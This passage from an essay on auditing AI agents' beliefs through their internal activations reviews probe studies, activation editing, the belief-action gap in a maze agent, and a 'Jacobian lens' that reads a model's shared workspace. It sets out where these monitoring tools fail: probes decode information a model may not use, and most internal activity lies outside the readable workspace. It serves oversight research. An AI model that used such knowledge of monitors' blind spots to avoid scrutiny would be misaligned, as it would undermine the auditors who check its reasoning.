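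The same formula would double count in the resignation case. Each report by itself raises the credence from 0.1 to 0.5, a correction of 0.4. Adding two corrections gives 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9, whether or not the second outlet copied the first. A third report would bring the total to 1.3, which isn't a valid probability. Later stages have to fix this, and in the small network they largely did. An early layer of a larger model may likewise show a mistake that the model later fixes, so an auditor reading its activations has to know which layer she is looking at.

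### From letters to stories

A network trained on one artificial process has nothing else to represent. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, and the models had to infer each process from the letters. The researchers scored their probes with R², which is 1 for perfect readings and 0 for readings no better than always guessing the average. For each combination of model and process, the probe on the best layer scored between 0.83 and 0.99.

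They also changed the activations to those a different belief would have produced, and the model's next prediction shifted to fit that belief. Inserting a random belief did not bring the prediction closer to the target. The activations usually held more information than the output used. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, but a simple readout from its activations could do better.

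These sequences consisted of the letters F, Q and V. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got closer to real language by hiding a process inside prose. While a Gemma model wrote ordinary text, he pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction was the hidden state, which usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. He trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these texts and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the texts were generated.

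The best probe had an R² of 0.49 and identified the correct state 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. But on the same material, a probe of a control model that had been trained on texts where the state could jump to any of the other seven had an R² of 0.41 and was correct 52 percent of the time. Much of the current state can be inferred from the words, so a probe can do fairly well even on a model that has learned the wrong rule for how the state changes, which may be the error an auditor is looking for.

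In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short machine-written stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening each story was after every sentence. Probes on activations from the story alone predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The readings changed sensibly. For example, happiness fell when the hero fell into a hole and rose again after a rescue. But the researchers planted no beliefs and chose the concepts by hand, and there is no correct figure for how sad a story is after its fourth sentence. The probes predicted what the model would have said if asked, so they can't show whether it updated correctly.

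Researchers can decode a complete belief state when they have designed the process that generates the symbols, and they can decode a few chosen judgements when a model reads ordinary prose. None of these studies decodes the whole belief state of a model reading ordinary text. Simplex, a research organisation behind much of the work on belief geometry, says it is still working towards large language models.

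### What a successful probe proves

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples. For the waterworks agent, they might collect thousands of reports, half of which mention digging near a pipe, and train a probe to tell the two halves apart from the agent's activations. If the probe succeeds on new reports, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds, but the agent may not have drawn any conclusion from it. Activations contain information about the words the model has just read, so the probe might respond to "excavator" even if the agent has never connected the excavator with its empty tank. A flexible probe could also learn that connection itself, and researchers could then wrongly attribute it to the agent.

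Balcells and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they trained some probes to read the beliefs of an observer who assumed the wrong process, one from the same family with different probabilities. These probes did better than the similarity between the right and wrong beliefs could explain. The activations evidently contained much general information about the sequence, from which a regression can construct beliefs the model may not hold.

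A stronger test is to edit the activations and see whether the model's behaviour follows, but an edit can change more than its target. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model numbers drawn at random around an average of 300. When they moved its activations in a straight line towards those for an average of 700, the model's predictions halfway along also became much more spread out, as if it had become less certain. The activations for different averages lie on a curve, and edits that followed the curve avoided most of this extra spread. An auditor who used the straight-line edit might conclude that the model links its beliefs about the average and the spread, when the edit itself had changed both.

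### Beliefs that do not settle the action

Even an accurate reading of an agent's beliefs is of limited use if the agent acts on something else. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a 9 × 9 grid maze, where the agent has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole grid as text, reasons in writing and chooses one of four moves. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions.

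They estimated the agent's belief about its position, the key and the door with probes. They estimated how much it valued each position by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that best explain the choices an agent has made. From these they calculated the expected regret of each move, meaning how much value the agent should expect to lose compared with choosing the best move in full knowledge of its situation. The regret has two parts:

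expected regret = R + I

R = value of the best move given the belief − value of the move taken

I = expected value of choosing with full knowledge − value of the best move given the belief

R is the belief-action gap, and I is the value of information. Suppose the waterworks agent has a credence of 0.7 that the valve is at fault and 0.3 that the pipe is. It can inspect only one of them, and finding the fault is worth 1. Inspecting the valve has an expected value of 0.7, and full knowledge would guarantee 1, so I, the loss that better evidence could remove, is 0.3. Inspecting the pipe instead has an expected value of 0.3, so R, the loss from acting against its own belief, is 0.4, and the total regret is 0.7.

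Okcu and colleagues compared moves the agent made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make immediately.

| Decisions | Expected regret | Belief-action gap (R) | Value of information (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| All, after reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |
| Situations new to the probes, before | 0.700 | 0.316 | 0.384 |
| Situations new to the probes, after | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.472 |

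Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to those implied by its decoded beliefs, but it also made the beliefs harder to decode. In new situations, the probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. A more precise estimate of its location therefore doesn't explain why the agent's moves improved.

The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. Values that explain the moves better also tend to make those moves look more sensible, so part of the fall in R may come from the better fit.

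To follow decisions as they formed, the researchers also stopped the agent at many points in its reasoning, made it choose a move immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically 49 percent of the way through the text. When the agent later stated its choice in writing, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Boppana and colleagues had found a similar lag on multiple-choice questions.

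For a smaller set of decisions, they also asked the agent at each point about its current situation, such as whether it held the key. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of six reported beliefs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. The agent switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of those cases. In three other failures, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

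An auditor who checked only these beliefs would have missed the reason for most changes of plan. But the agent could see the whole grid, so it had little to learn and was mostly working out a route. An agent that receives new evidence, as the waterworks agent does, might show a much closer link between its beliefs and its actions. Even in the maze, adding the reports to other signals improved predictions of when the agent was about to abandon a good move.

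To find out what controls the choice, Okcu and colleagues changed the reasoning text in some trials and the activations in others. They edited activations for up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a readout could predict quite well how settled the decision was.

| Change | How often the agent switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence stating that its second choice is correct | 62.5% to 100%, depending on how sure it was |
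| Push the activations towards a chosen move | 3.6% |
| Push them equally hard in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace all the activations at these tokens with those from another decision | 20.8% at the best layer |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases. When the researchers combined the description of one situation with reasoning from another, the agent usually preferred the move that matched the reasoning. These results are somewhat reassuring for overseers who audit written reasoning, because the text clearly influences what the agent does. But they give auditors less reason to expect that a readable site in the activations also controls the action.

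Okcu and colleagues caution that the agent may still use the information, even though their edits at these layers did not reliably control its move. The readout also predicted how firmly the agent had decided, which is different from which move it had chosen. They add that a probe shows only what can be decoded, that the inferred values may not be the agent's true ones, and that a small maze with fixed rules is a limited test. Balcells and colleagues did change predictions by editing decoded beliefs, so the outcome probably depends on the task and on where researchers intervene.

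### A workspace that many processes read

Probes need labels, which means that someone has to decide in advance what to look for. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that avoids this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer's, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J, which they use to score every word in the model's vocabulary:

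word scores = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )

Here h is the list of activations, W is the model's own conversion from final activations to word scores, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The highest-scoring words form a short, readable list, and they need not appear in the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that this list included "ERROR" when a Claude model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, and "fake" when it read search results designed to manipulate it. An auditor could use such a list to detect that an agent distrusts a source before the agent has written anything about it.

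The researchers compare these patterns to a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read, as in the theory that Shanahan and Baars applied to the frame problem. In one test, they asked a model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The same edit changed all four answers, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Cohen and colleagues found that edits to a model's weights often fail to change related answers. If a model keeps one shared record of a belief and uses it for many purposes, an auditor can check that record instead of every consequence.

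Another test shows that some processes do not use the shared workspace. A model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor who looked only at the workspace would have concluded that the model took the passage for French, and would have missed that another part of the model was treating it as Spanish. The researchers caused this conflict, and it is unclear how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

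Anthropic reports that the workspace can hold only a few dozen concepts and that over nine tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. When the researchers removed the workspace's contents, the model's success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but it could still write fluently and pull facts out of a passage. A revision that takes several steps, such as inferring a burst pipe from the roadworks and then an empty tank from the burst pipe, would therefore probably pass through the workspace, though growing more confident after a second news report might not.

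The lens also gives words without credences. From a list containing "resigned", "report" and "confirmed", an auditor could not tell whether the agent had moved to 0.5 or 0.9, or whether it had treated the second report as independent. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of outside questions to the team, which changed its report partly in response. Anthropic has released the code for the lens, so others can try the method on open models.

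### Why a reading is not yet an audit

Even if these tools improve until a probe can accurately read any belief an auditor names, the auditor will still have to decide which beliefs to name. If nobody thinks of the roadworks, nobody trains a probe for them, and the readings for the pump, the valve and the gauge may all look fine. This is the holists' problem of relevance, now applied to the choice of probes. Methods that need no labels, such as the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders, reduce the problem because they can reveal concepts the auditor didn't expect. They help much less when the agent has overlooked a fact, because a concept that plays no part in its reasoning may not appear in its activations.

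Reading beliefs separately can also hide whether they are consistent with one another. Okcu and colleagues read the agent's position, key and door with three probes, multiplied the resulting probabilities and removed impossible combinations. This is a reasonable way to estimate a belief state, but the result is always coherent, even if the agent's beliefs are not. If an auditor treated the councillors' votes the same way, she would get three credences of 0.5 and miss the impossible beliefs about pairs. To find that fault, she would also need a probe for each pair and a way to combine the readings that allows them to conflict.

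Reading every combination of answers from the activations soon becomes impossible as questions are added. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, and 12 yes-or-no questions already have that many combinations of answers. A model that holds beliefs about thousands of things must compress them, presumably by storing many of them separately. The auditor would need to know which dependences between beliefs the compression preserves, because a model that stores "the second outlet reported it" separately from "the second outlet reprints the first" may never combine the two.

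The hardest part is deciding whether a belief is right. In the experiments with hidden Markov processes, the researchers built the process, so they could calculate the correct belief after every symbol. They needed those correct beliefs even to train the probes. Nobody can calculate the correct belief about a company's resignation rumours. If a probe reads a credence of 0.9 and the agent also states 0.9, the auditor learns that the agent is reporting its belief accurately, but she still doesn't know whether the second newsroom did its own reporting.

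A model whose activations match an ideal belief state can still be wrong about the world, for example if it learned from news outlets that always work independently. The auditor also can't just check whether beliefs move towards the truth, because a correct revision can move away from it. Simplex describes a model trained on sequences from 29 coins with different biases. If the model then sees tosses of a fair coin, its predictions should at first get worse. After one head, an observer who doesn't know which coin she has should put the probability of another at about 0.66, because coins biased towards heads have become more likely, even though the true probability is 0.5.

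The readings still have uses despite these objections. They could show that an agent's belief changed at a point where its text mentions no evidence. They could also separate two kinds of mistake that look identical from outside. If the activations show that the agent recognised the second report as a reprint but its credence still rose to 0.9, the mistake was in how it combined its beliefs. If they show no sign that it recognised the reprint, the mistake was probably a failure to notice it.

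### A test with errors nobody has named

Researchers could test both uses on the same mix of independent and copied news reports that they would use to test written reasoning. They would train a probe to recognise copies, then edit the activations so that the probe's output changed from "copied" to "independent". If the agent's credence moved from 0.5 to 0.9, and its later actions changed to match, the probe would have found a belief that the agent uses. If only the probe's output changed, it would have found information that the agent carries but does not act on. Before drawing that second conclusion, they would have to edit several layers and token positions, because the outcome seems to depend so much on where they edit.

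The larger claim, that reading the state saves the auditor from inferring it, should be tested with auditors who don't know what they are looking for. One group would get the agent's answers and written reasoning, and another would get these and every tool for reading activations. Both would look for mistakes that the agent had made on its own, of kinds that nobody had described to them. If the second group found far more, including facts the agent had overlooked, activations would give a view of the whole belief state that local checks lack. If its advantage appeared only after someone told it which beliefs to read, probes would improve local checks, but the auditor would still have to choose which beliefs to check.
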